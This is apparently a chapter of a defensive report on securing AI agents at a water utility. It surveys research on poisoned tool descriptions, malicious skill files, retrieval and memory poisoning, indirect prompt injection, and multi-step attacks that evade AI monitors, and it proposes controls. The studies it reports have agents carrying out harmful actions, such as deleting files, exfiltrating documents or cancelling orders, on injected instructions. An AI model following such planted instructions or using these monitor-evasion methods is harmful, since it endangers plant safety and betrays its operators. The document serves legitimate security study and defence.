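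In *SEAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned tool descriptions can lose their effect in long tasks. They gave agents a 20-round task and a malicious tool disguised as a translator. Its description told the agent to call it whenever a certain piece of corrupted text appeared. For most models, the attack worked less often the later the text appeared, and some hardly ever called the tool in late rounds. The researchers suspected that as the record of earlier steps grew, the models stopped mentioning the corrupted text in their written reasoning. To test this, they began the reasoning with a few words about the text. A small model that had ignored the tool then called it about 90% of the time in every round.

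Zhou and colleagues' method, SEAL, optimises the planted text so that the model's reasoning mentions it without such help. They tested it in seven MCP scenarios, such as map queries and film recommendations, and varied the round in which the trigger appeared. On one small model, a version of SEAL succeeded in 39 of 52 trials and plain tool poisoning in 4. On another, SEAL succeeded in 47 and plain poisoning in 38, so plant operators can't count on the effect of poisoning wearing off. An automatic auditor that read tool descriptions caught cruder attacks but missed all the SEAL descriptions, probably because they looked like ordinary guidance on handling garbled or contradictory text. A second AI model that monitored the agent's reasoning missed most of the successful attacks, and in one scenario it blocked half of the harmless runs.

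### Skill files

A skill is a folder of written instructions, and sometimes scripts, for one kind of job. The agent opens it when a task seems to call for it. A pump vendor might supply one for diagnosing dosing faults. Many defences against prompt injection try to keep instructions apart from data, which is of little use here because a skill consists of instructions the agent is supposed to follow.

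*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) planted harmful instructions in 23 skills for work such as document editing, payments and healthcare, and built 202 tests for coding agents. Some instructions were plainly harmful, such as deleting all files. Others were harmful only in some contexts. For example, backing up every edited document to an outside server is sensible when the company runs the server, but it lets an attacker steal the documents if the attacker runs it.

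Without a policy to settle whether the context-dependent instructions were acceptable, agents followed them in 41% to 79% of tests, depending on the model. They followed the plainly harmful ones in 8.5% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 68% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini). These rates are for single attempts, and moving a failed instruction to another line of the file could make it work. Hiding the harmful step in a script raised the attacker's success rate from 54% to 72% for context-dependent instructions and from 54% to 63% for plainly harmful ones, often because the agent ran the script without reading it. A plant that reviews a vendor's skill therefore has to read the scripts as well as the procedure.

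Schmotz and colleagues also used LLMs to screen skills before installation. The models approved 88% to 99% of clean skills and caught most of the tampered ones, but most models also rejected many skills whose added instruction the company's policy explicitly allowed. For a plant with unusual but legitimate procedures, such screening is useful for flagging skills for human review but not precise enough to decide which ones to install.

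### What each control can and cannot detect

Signing protects a file on its way to the buyer. The vendor uses a secret key to compute a short code from the file's contents, and the buyer's software checks the code with a matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the secret key signed this file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the file is safe. A vendor that unknowingly trained its model on 100 poisoned traces will sign the backdoored model, and the signature will be valid. Sanna modelled the altered tools on the compromise of XZ Utils, a widely used compression library. One of the project's own maintainers hid a backdoor in official releases, so checking where the releases came from would not have exposed it.

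A component inventory lists each component with its version and source. For an agent, it should include prompt templates, tool descriptions, skill files and the origin of any fine-tuning data, as well as software packages. Chu has published a reference format for such lists, with a program that validates entries. If news breaks of tampering with a package, the utility can check within minutes whether it uses that package. An inventory can't reveal tampering that nobody has discovered yet.

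Pinning a version means accepting one exact version of a component and refusing any other until someone has approved it. This is the most direct defence against a rug pull, as long as the pin covers the description as well as the code. The utility can store a fingerprint of each approved description, a short string that changes whenever the text does, and disconnect the tool if its current description no longer matches the fingerprint. Pinning doesn't protect against a component that was malicious from the start, and it delays security fixes along with other updates. It also can't control software that runs on someone else's computer, so the weather service could start returning false forecasts without changing its description.

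In a staged update, engineers run the new version first on a copy of the agent that has no connection to the plant, then on one that only advises, and only later on the agent in normal use. At each stage, they can run behavioural tests on a fixed set of cases, checking the agent's tool calls as well as its answers. This catches crude tampering and honest mistakes (an update can change behaviour without any attack, a form of drift), but it misses a backdoor if the trigger doesn't appear at any stage.

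Testers can slightly improve their odds of finding a trigger by considering what makes one practical. In one comparison by Boisvert and colleagues, with 5% of the web data poisoned, a natural-sounding trigger worked in 98% of tasks and a random-looking string of the same length in 8%. Tests might therefore include notices, footers and reference lines like those in real plant documents. Testers cannot try every possible wording, though, and an attacker who can poison more of the data can make random strings work as well.

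Chu found no published defence against slow or dormant attacks on the ecosystem layer, which in that survey includes most of the supply chain. A utility should therefore plan for a compromised component that passes every check, and limit what it could do. Schmotz and colleagues recommend giving each skill only the access it needs and requiring context-aware authorisation before any action with outside effects. At the water works, the operator's approval and the PLC's fixed dosing limits already partly limit what any compromised component could do.

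### Quick prompt fixes and slow maintenance

If the utility learns that a tool it uses has been misleading agents elsewhere, an engineer could add a warning to the agent's standing prompt the same day. Repairing an agent's behaviour by rewording its instructions is called prompt patching. Plants change much more slowly, because operators schedule outages well in advance and engineers have good reason to test a change thoroughly and then leave the system alone.

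If a prompt fix waits for the next maintenance window, the agent stays exposed until then. But a new prompt can change the agent's behaviour in cases unrelated to the attack, so the old acceptance tests no longer show that it behaves correctly. And if engineers get used to editing the prompt outside the normal change procedure, an intruder's edit will look like another fix.

Adding rules to the prompt is also an unreliable fix. Schmotz and colleagues found that, across three models, a written rule against the harmful action reduced how often agents carried it out from 47% to 26% on average. With the rule in place, the rate was 44% when the attacker also controlled one sentence in the skill's short description, which the agent loads at the start. Some models even became less likely to carry out an action after the prompt had authorised it.

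In an emergency, it is better to disconnect the tool or withdraw its access rights in ordinary software. The agent then can't call the tool, however the model interprets its instructions, and the model no longer receives the tool's description. The utility has to know beforehand that it can manage without the tool. It can deploy a reworded prompt later, once the prompt has passed the same tests as any other update.

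How long it takes to replace an agent's prompt depends partly on where the agent runs and what it can write to. The water works' agent runs on the business network and only proposes setpoints, so engineers can replace its prompt while the pumps keep running. If the agent wrote setpoints directly to the PLC, the same edit would be a change to the control system, and the utility might have to wait for a planned outage to make it.

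## Poisoned documents and memory in retrieval-augmented generation

Engineers replace an agent's model or prompt deliberately and can test the change beforehand. The facts the agent works from change during routine work, whenever someone files a new manual or closes a work order. An attacker who wants a wrong chlorine dose can put a false sentence where the agent will retrieve it, without changing the model, prompt or tools.

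### How retrieval works

1. Software splits each document into passages, often a few paragraphs long, and stores each passage as a separate item.
2. An encoder, a small neural network, converts each passage into a vector, which is a list of hundreds of numbers. Its training gives passages on similar subjects vectors that point in similar directions.
3. When a query arrives, an encoder converts it into a vector too, and the software computes how similar this vector is to that of each passage.
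4. The software ranks the passages by similarity and keeps the top few. Experiments often use five.
5. It inserts those passages into the prompt next to the question, and the model generates an answer.

A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a query q and a passage p,

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

The dot product q · p multiplies the entries of the two vectors pair by pair and adds up the results. ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if the query vector is (3, 4) and the passage vector is (5, 12), the dot product is 15 + 48 = 63, the lengths are 5 and 13, and the score is 63/65, or about 0.97.

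The score shows only whether a passage is about the same subject as the question, not whether the passage is true, current or from a reliable source.

### What a planted passage must do

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that exploits this ranking, and much later work builds on its analysis. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, and can add a few passages to the store but can't read the store or query the model. The attacker wants the model, which sees only the top-ranked passages, to give the false answer as often as possible. The attack must therefore meet two conditions.

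- The retrieval condition is that the planted passage ranks among those the software keeps. Otherwise it never reaches the prompt and can't affect the answer.
- The generation condition is that the passage leads the model to the false answer. Zou and colleagues require this to happen when the passage is alone in the prompt, on the reasoning that it will then probably also work alongside others.

A poisoned passage must be retrieved and must also lead the model to the false answer, and these conditions can conflict. When Zou and colleagues used passages that repeated the question and contained no false answer, the software always retrieved them, but the attack succeeded 3% of the time. When they optimised the text only to force the false answer, the software never retrieved it, and the attack succeeded 2% of the time. They therefore wrote each passage in two parts, one to match the question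 and one to assert the false answer. With five such passages per question in a store of 2,681,468 genuine texts, the attack succeeded on 97 of 100 general-knowledge questions when GPT-4 supplied the answers.

That figure depends on a set-up that favours the attacker. The software retrieved five passages and the attacker had planted five, so the model usually saw nothing else. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) repeated the attack on a small open model, Llama-3-8B. With five planted passages, 96 of 100 responses contained the false answer. With one planted passage 60 did, and with none 17 did. In all 96 cases, at least one planted passage was still enough to produce the false answer when the researchers removed the other four. The extra passages therefore seem to help mainly by crowding out the true ones.

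The generation condition also has exceptions. Dahal and Xiong wrote passages meant to mislead only in combination with a genuine passage. Of 311 attempts, 27 produced the false answer, and only 7 of those needed both passages. A reviewer who tests each new passage on its own would miss these rare cases.

### A revised manual at the water works

Suppose the water works' own procedure limits the chlorine dose to 2.0 milligrams per litre (mg/L), and the PLC accepts anything up to 4.0 mg/L. The pump supplier then issues a revised manual that gives the limit as 3.5 mg/L. The effect on retrieval is the same whether an intruder altered the figure before delivery or the supplier made a mistake. A clerk files the manual, and the software splits it into passages and indexes them.

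An operator then asks the agent for the highest chlorine dose the works may use. The software keeps the top three passages. All the figures in this example, including the similarity scores below, are invented.

| Rank | Passage | Limit it gives | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Revised manual, section headed "Highest chlorine dose" | 3.5 mg/L | 0.97 |
| 2 | Revised manual, quick-start table | 3.5 mg/L | 0.93 |
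| 3 | Revised manual, list of changes from the last edition | 3.5 mg/L, replacing 2.0 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Water works' own procedure | 2.0 mg/L | 0.86 |
| 5 | Old work order for the pump | None | 0.71 |

The manual ranks higher because its wording is closer to the question. The procedure gives the limit in the middle of a paragraph about water sampling, so its vector reflects sampling as well as dosing. In the two-number example above, that vector might be (12, 5), which scores 56/65, or 0.86. Since the procedure ranks fourth, the model never receives the true limit. The attacker needed only one document, because a manual repeats important values and the software splits it into separate passages.

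The agent proposes 3.2 mg/L and cites the manual, and the PLC accepts the value. If the operator checks the manual, the 3.5 is there. The citation shows that the agent read the page correctly, but that is no reason to believe what the page says.

### How current models respond to a false update

If the manual had given the limit only once, the true passage would have ranked second, and the model would have had to answer from contradictory passages. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested similar situations with one planted passage of at most 100 words and general-knowledge questions that the system had previously answered correctly. On OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a passage that simply asserted the false answer succeeded for 30% to 46% of questions, depending on the question set. A passage that presented the false answer as an update to the old one succeeded for 69% to 91%. On GPT-5.2, the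 rates were 40% to 66% and 80% to 91%, respectively.

This is the closest match in these experiments to the revised manual. It poses a problem for a plant because genuine revisions also replace old values, and a model that rejected every update would keep giving operators obsolete limits.

The update method comes from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) expanded it into a short story in which invented events overturn the accepted answer and several authorities endorse the new one. This worked for 61% to 91% of questions on four small open models. However, the document stores were small, and one contained fewer than 130 genuine passages. The lowest rates came from the largest store, with 9,139 passages, although the question sets also differed. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*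 (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that 13 attacks worked well on standard datasets but much less well on expanded versions. Even so, a large store may give a utility little protection if only one or two of its passages state the dosing limit.

The success rates on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 may be too high, because Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the response contained the false answer. Dahal and Xiong had another AI model judge the 100 responses from their one-passage test. Of these, 60 contained the false answer, but the judge found that 35 endorsed it and gave no clear verdict on 9. A response such as "The revised manual says 3.5, but your own procedure says 2.0" would count as a successful attack because it contains the false limit, even though it is the most useful response the agent could give an operator.

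### Defences that act on the retrieved passages

Zhurekbay and colleagues also tested five published defences. For the passage framed as an update, they measured attack success across the three question sets. This test did not include GPT-5.5.

| Defence | GPT-5.2 | Mistral-7B, a small open model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80–91% | 70–85% |
| Reword the query before searching | 74–94% | 61–86% |
| Remove passages that conflict with others or with the model's training | 69–74% | 67–78% |
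| Tell the model to be sceptical of the passages | 16–37% | 62–81% |
| Answer from separate groups of passages, then vote | 12–33% | 16–37% |
| Have the model reconcile the passages with its training | 4–8% | 45–58% |

GPT-5.2's best result probably wouldn't carry over to the water works, because the questions concerned public facts that the model could have learned in training. The dosing limit for one town's works was most likely not in its training data. Voting doesn't rely on the model's knowledge, but it needs most of the passages to be accurate, and in the invented example all three were false.

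Instructions to be sceptical can make a model more likely to endorse false answers. In Dahal and Xiong's tests on Llama-3-8B, a prompt urging caution about unreliable evidence raised endorsement of the false answer from 35% to 61% on one question set and from 42% to 55% on another. An instruction that helps GPT-5.2 may therefore worsen the answers of a smaller model that a plant runs on its own computers.

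Other defences flag unusual similarity scores. In Dahal and Xiong's tests, two such detectors, set to a 1% false-alarm rate, caught 59 of 60 false answers when there was one planted passage. They caught none of 96 when there were five, presumably because the planted passages no longer stood out from the rest. On a second question set, they caught only about half of the single-passage cases.

In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) added keyword matching to vector search. On 67,941 posts from a computer-security forum, vector search alone retrieved both halves of a two-document attack in 19 of 50 trials, while the combined search never retrieved both. When Thornton optimised the attack against both kinds of search, it succeeded in 20% to 44% of trials. Combined search needs few extra resources and is worth having, but it would offer little protection against the revised manual, which contains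 all the keywords a genuine manual would.

A filter described in *RAGuard* (2026) reduced measured attack success to zero on one question set. It must run the model six times for each query that retrieves five passages, and coordinated attacks that use several passages remain an open problem.

### False values in long-term memory

Many agents also keep a long-term memory, a store of notes that they write themselves and that carries over from one session to the next. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four ways an agent comes to write these notes. It may follow an instruction in a text to remember something, or an instruction in its standing prompt to save whatever seems important. The model may also summarise a long session before the software discards it, or turn a completed job into a reusable procedure.

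A false dosing limit can enter memory through the standing prompt's rule or through a summary without containing any instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions will miss it. A claim is more likely to survive summarising if it is repeated, and manuals repeat their limits. Typically, nothing checks an entry before it goes into memory or reliably records its source. When Dash and colleagues attacked two general-purpose agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, about half of the attacks placed the attacker's content in memory.

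At the water works, the agent might save "highest chlorine dose 3.5 mg/L" in May. In June, the supplier withdraws the manual and the utility deletes it. In July, the agent retrieves its own note and proposes 3.2 mg/L, then saves a new note that 3.2 mg/L is within the limit. Deleting the May note would leave the July note in place.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, use "persistence" for the survival of the original entry and "propagation" for its spread to new or rewritten entries. They gave agents long sequences of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and added malicious text to a single tool result in each sequence. All five memory systems they tested were susceptible, to very different degrees. Tailoring the text to the memory system raised attack success by about 2% to 31%. Chu, who surveyed work up to April 2026, found no benchmark for attacks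 that span sessions, so this kind of evidence is recent.

Commercial assistants have the same weakness. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports experiments in which outside content led ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store invented facts about the user, which could affect later sessions. Prompts meant to prevent this worked inconsistently.

An attacker who shares an agent with other users may not need to plant a document. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes an attack called MINJA, in which an ordinary user's questions leave misleading records that the agent later applies to other users' requests. According to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), MINJA's reported success rate was over 95% for planting records and, on most datasets, over 70% for the whole attack, but largely under idealised conditions. Giving each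 user a separate memory would keep a contractor's records away from the operator, but it would also stop operators from benefiting from what the agent learned with their colleagues. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes dedicated work on defences as limited.

### Passages the user may not see

Retrieval can expose confidential information even when every document is true. Suppose the indexing software runs under an account that can read the whole library, and only similarity to the question determines which documents reach the prompt. A contractor who asks why the dosing pump went offline could then get an answer based on the plant's confidential network diagram. *SoK* compares this to insecure direct object reference, a web flaw in which a site returns any record a visitor requests without checking whether the visitor is allowed to see it.

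A permission filter attaches each document's access rights to all its passages and, before ranking, drops the passages the user isn't allowed to read. Filtering later is weaker, because once a passage is in the prompt, its content can appear in the answer. Telling the model to keep the passage secret only adds text to the prompt and doesn't enforce the restriction.

The filter fails if the index holds an outdated copy of the access rights. For example, a contractor whose project ended in March can still retrieve the project's documents in April. Restrictions may also no longer apply once the agent reuses what it has read. If it copies details from the network diagram into a work order, everyone who can open the work order can read them. An agent that runs on a schedule has no user whose rights could limit the search, so it needs narrow rights of its own.

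None of this protects against the false dosing limit, because the operator is allowed to read the pump manual. To keep false documents out, the utility has to control who can write to the store.

### Checking documents and the values in them

The utility can restrict the store to approved sources and hold each new file until an engineer has reviewed it. Conventional software can list the numbers that differ from the previous edition, so the engineer need not reread the whole manual. These measures keep out stray files and careless uploads, but they fail when an approved supplier sends a false value with a convincing reason for the change. Such a reason may persuade a busy reviewer as easily as it persuades a model. When Zhurekbay and colleagues removed the explanation of why the old answer was wrong from their attack passages, the attacks' success rate against models fell by an average of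 17 percentage points.

Document provenance is a record of each passage's source, edition, date and approver. It lets the operator see that the 3.5 comes from a manual that arrived two weeks ago, and lets an investigator find every other passage from the same file. Conventional software should attach this record to the answer because a model can't reliably identify which text in its prompt a statement came from, as Dash and colleagues explain. But provenance can't expose a false value from a genuine source, such as the altered manual, which did come from the supplier.

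Safety-critical values are better taken from a controlled database than from retrieved documents. The utility can keep its dosing limits in a database that the agent can only read and that engineers change only through the plant's formal change procedure. Conventional code compares every proposed dose with the database and rejects anything above 2.0 mg/L, even if the manual gives a higher limit. This check works however the false value got into the document store, and its limit can be tighter than the PLC's fixed one.

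However, the check covers only what someone has entered in the database. Without a minimum dose, it passes a proposal that is too low. It can't assess advice that contains no number, such as a false statement that the pump needs no inspection this year. It also misses an error in the pump's stated output per stroke, because the proposed dose still looks normal. The code must compare values of the same quantity, since the dose added at the works differs from the concentration left at the tap.

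If the utility discovers a poisoned manual, engineers should first stop any automatic import from the supplier's website, or the next import may bring the file back. They then have to delete every passage and vector made from the file and rebuild the index from approved originals. Memory is harder to clean because the agent may have written further notes based on the false ones. Restoring a copy of the memory from before the manual arrived removes all of these notes, but also any useful knowledge the agent has gained since, and the utility has to know when the manual arrived. It must also separately find any work orders and written procedures that people have based on the false limit.

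Most of these controls miss an honest error in an approved manual. Suppose a technical writer at the supplier copied the limit from the page for a different system. The manual's provenance is complete, the supplier will confirm the figure if asked, and the text contains no suspicious wording for a detector to find. The controlled database also fails if an engineer filled it in from the same manual, because the code then compares two copies of the same wrong limit. The database entry therefore needs an independent basis, such as the utility's own design calculation or a regulator's limit. A chlorine analyser downstream of the pump can also reveal the mistake, but only after the overdosed water has reached it.

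## Prompt injection through the text and data an agent reads

A false dosing limit misleads an agent, but the agent is still working on the operator's request. After a successful prompt injection, the operator's request no longer determines what the agent does. For example, a sentence in a work order can get the agent to close all open orders for a pump.

### Why a model can't enforce the difference between instructions and data

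Web developers solved a similar problem, called SQL injection, in programs that use databases. Many programs query their databases with written commands in a language called SQL. If a program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a search box, the visitor can type a piece of SQL and the database may run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the visitor's text, and sends the text separately. The database settles the structure of the command before it fills in the placeholder, so it treats any text as a value to search for, even a command to delete the customer table.

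A language model has no such placeholder, because the prompt, the retrieved pages and the tool results all reach it as one text. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to rank the parts. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's version, the instruction hierarchy, in which instructions from the system's developers outrank the user's, which outrank anything in a tool result. But the model learns this ranking from examples, so unusual wording can overcome it, whereas a database applies its rule every time.

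Developers also can't train a model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because agents often need to follow those instructions. For example, an operator who asks for a plan to restart a pump wants the agent to use the manual's procedure. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

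### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In a direct injection, the attacker sends the text to the agent themselves. A contractor who is only allowed to ask about open work orders could type a message disguised as an instruction from the developers, requesting the plant's network diagram. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in something the agent reads while working for someone else. The same contractor could write the instruction into a work order for a pump and wait for an operator to ask the agent about that pump.

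Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The attacker is again the user, but the target is the developer's safety rules. Resistance to jailbreaking gives a plant little protection against injection, because the actions an attacker wants, such as closing a work order or proposing a setpoint, are usually part of the agent's job.

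Wallace and colleagues used a direct injection against an AI agent that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. The attacker was GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find injections. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red sent the agent a message with false metadata that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. GPT-Red also got it to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The false metadata could work only because the agent inferred the sender's identity from text that the sender controlled. Conventional software could have checked the sender's account instead.

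### Ways in at a plant

Apart from tests on simulated plants and control rooms, such as NRT-Bench and an experiment with SCADA, the main evidence comes from office and software agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest set of attacks, which came from a public competition. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant for urgent e-mails, and a fake marketing e-mail in the inbox contains the injection. In a successful attack, the assistant marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of the summary. At the water works, the same attack could hide a supplier's recall notice.

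| Channel | Who could write to it | Evidence outside simulated plants |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor e-mails | Anyone who can e-mail the plant | Demonstrated in office assistants, including a commercial product (EchoLeak) |
| Work orders | Technicians and contractors | Only proposed; Dziemian and colleagues demonstrated attacks through similar free-text fields, such as messages and reviews |
| Log entries | Anyone whose input a device or program records | Only proposed for plant logs; Wallace and colleagues demonstrated an attack through a coding agent's terminal output |
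| Equipment labels | Anyone who can reach the machine with a sticker | Only proposed; Dziemian and colleagues demonstrated attacks through web pages that agents read as screenshots |
| Alarm text | Engineers who configure alarms; device vendors | Only proposed |

The attack through terminal output is a fair model for attacks through log entries. Wallace and colleagues placed a false diagnostic message about a missing required check in a command's output. GPT-5.5 added the attacker's program to the project and ran it, while GPT-5.6 ignored the message. Attackers can also use hidden text in software issues (users' bug reports) in a similar way.

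Alarm text is probably the least attractive of the five to an attacker. Someone who can edit it usually has engineering access, and could change the alarm threshold directly. The exception is text that a vendor's device generates, since the vendor may have no other access to the plant.

### What recent tests found

In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025, in 41 scenarios involving office tools, coding and computer screens. An attack generally had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues regard these as upper limits for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which tool call to target. An outsider attacking a utility would have to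 guess the contents of the conversation and the right tool call.

Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also tended to work on other models. A selected set of 44 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on those models. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a special control panel, worked with minor changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which model a plant uses.

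Newer models resist prompt injection better. According to Anthropic's figures, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker has a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5 with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. For the previous model, Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. Anthropic also measured success rates within 15 attempts of 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer. OpenAI's own test, in which GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in scenarios like the competition's, gave a success rate below 4%. That rate is an average per attempt, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's 20.0% within 15 attempts.

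The Decoder reports that Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. That is a good result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, up to about 2% of attacks could still succeed.

### One success in many attempts

An attacker rarely has to stop after one failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one success is

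1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each injection attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after 69 attempts and about a 99.3% chance after 500. A contractor who put an injection in each of ten work orders a week would reach 500 attempts within a year. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate as a meaningful risk.

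We can check the formula against published results, because several give the rate for one attempt and for many. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Opus 4.5. VentureBeat gives those for Opus 4.6, which was working through a graphical interface without extra safeguards.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
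|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are all lower than the formula predicts. One likely reason is that some targets are easier to break than others. If half of all scenarios break 2% of the time and the other half never do, the average is 1%, but 500 attempts at each will break only about half of them. The competition shows the same pattern. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, or roughly 320 each. At 0.5% per attempt, about 30 scenarios should have broken at least once, but only 13 did. This is a rough comparison because participants chose their own scenarios. Repeating nearly the same text also adds little, since text that failed once will probably fail again on the same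 model.

Attack attempts can also be dependent in a way that helps the attacker, who can learn from earlier attempts. In one of Wallace and colleagues' experiments, an attacking model that could see the results of its earlier attempts succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) went further by using 16 AI agents for each attack, in eight teams that shared notes and their best attempts, with 320 tries in total. The 100 scenarios were synthetic, and the attacker's goal was always a tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as logging someone's blood pressure while the agent was booking a tutor. With Google's Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, the swarm succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and 34% within 320. At a constant success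 rate per try, it would have reached only about 26% by then. The gap could be partly chance with so few scenarios, but it is in the direction one would expect if the agents were learning.

The attacker's ability mattered a great deal. Three weaker Gemini models attacking Argon succeeded in at most 1% of scenarios within 150 tries. When Argon was the attacker, it succeeded in 99% of scenarios against each of three open models that a plant could run on its own computers, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Kurakin and colleagues chose mostly harmless goals so that a model couldn't pass the test just by recognising harm. This makes the results more relevant to plants, where a harmful setpoint usually looks like any other setpoint. However, the researchers switched off the safeguards that Google normally runs outside its models.

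A utility that counted failed attempts could block a contractor long before the five-hundredth attempt. But GPT-Red first practised on a simulation of the vending machine, and someone who knows roughly how the water works' agent is set up could practise on a simulation of that agent. The utility would then see only the attempts most likely to work.

### Attacks spread over a long task

A single sentence requesting a forbidden action is fairly easy to spot. *ECLIPSE* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead spreads the attack over many steps so that no single piece of text reveals the goal. The attacker is the user and also controls the descriptions and results of some of the agent's tools.

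1. The attacker picks a goal that the agent would refuse if asked outright. A copy of the agent in a sandbox works out a series of tool calls that would achieve it.
2. Software runs the series in the sandbox and repairs it until each step prepares the next.
3. A model turns the series into an ordinary-looking request that mentions neither the tools nor the goal.
4. The attacker rewrites the descriptions of the tools so that each presents the next step as normal procedure.
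5. If the agent strays from the series while working, the attacker's software adds a note to the latest tool result that points it back.

At the water works, a contractor who also operates a connected document tool might ask for a complete handover report. The tool's descriptions could list the network diagram as a standard attachment and an outside archive as the usual place to file reports.

Zhao and colleagues used simulated tools to test ECLIPSE on 120 harmful tasks, nearly all of which needed at least five tool calls. Most tasks concerned data theft or tampering with software, and none took place in a plant. The filter in the last column is another AI model that monitors the agent.

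| Model | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.8 Opus | 93.3% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.8% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.5% | 60.0% |
| Kimi-k3-104b | 94.2% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-3.8-27b | 87.3% | 36.9% |

These rates are far higher than the developers' figures, largely because this attacker has more control. A stranger who can only add text to a work order couldn't mount this attack. Zhao and colleagues also tested parts of the attack separately on a DeepSeek model with the filter. The disguised request alone succeeded in 27.5% of tasks, and adding notes to tool results raised this to 37.5%. With rewritten tool descriptions but no notes, the rate was 66.7%, and with everything combined it was 69.2%. Pinning approved tool descriptions, which already helps against tools that turn malicious after installation, would therefore remove the most effective part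 of the attack.

### Training models to resist injection

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found no type of defence that did well on robustness, cost and coverage together. One advantage of training models to resist prompt injection is that the plant doesn't need to build anything, since the resistance comes with the model.

Early results overstated how well trained models resist prompt injection. MetaSecAlign's developers reported that attacks on their model, which is trained to resist injected instructions, succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks with a fixed set of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used an automated search that revised each attack according to how the model responded, and succeeded 96% of the time. StruQ, which trains a model to keep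 instructions apart from data, failed in every case tested. The paper concludes that training on a fixed collection of attacks doesn't generalise to new ones, and that attacks have to be optimised during training.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, and a group of defending models against each other. They rewarded GPT-Red for successful injections and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original tasks, then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One of GPT-Red's most effective attacks imitated the target's own written reasoning, so that the target treated the attacker's plan as its own. Resistance to direct injections of this kind rose from 5.2% in GPT-5.1 to 95.9% in GPT-5.6. On attacks and scenarios kept out of training, GPT-5.6's resistance was lower, between just over 50% and 89%.

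Training of this kind helps, but the strength of the attackers used in training limits how well it protects the model. Weaker attackers succeeded in at most about 3% of scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries, while a copy of Argon succeeded in 13%. A plant may keep the same model for years while attackers switch to stronger ones.

### Filtering and marking untrusted text

An input classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an injection. Nasr and colleagues tested four classifiers with an adaptive attack, which got past three more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful injections looked like office rules, such as a note that company policy requires deleting a tracking file after every change to the calendar. A plant's documents contain many similar sentences, so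 a filter strict enough to catch these injections would also block a lot of genuine work orders.

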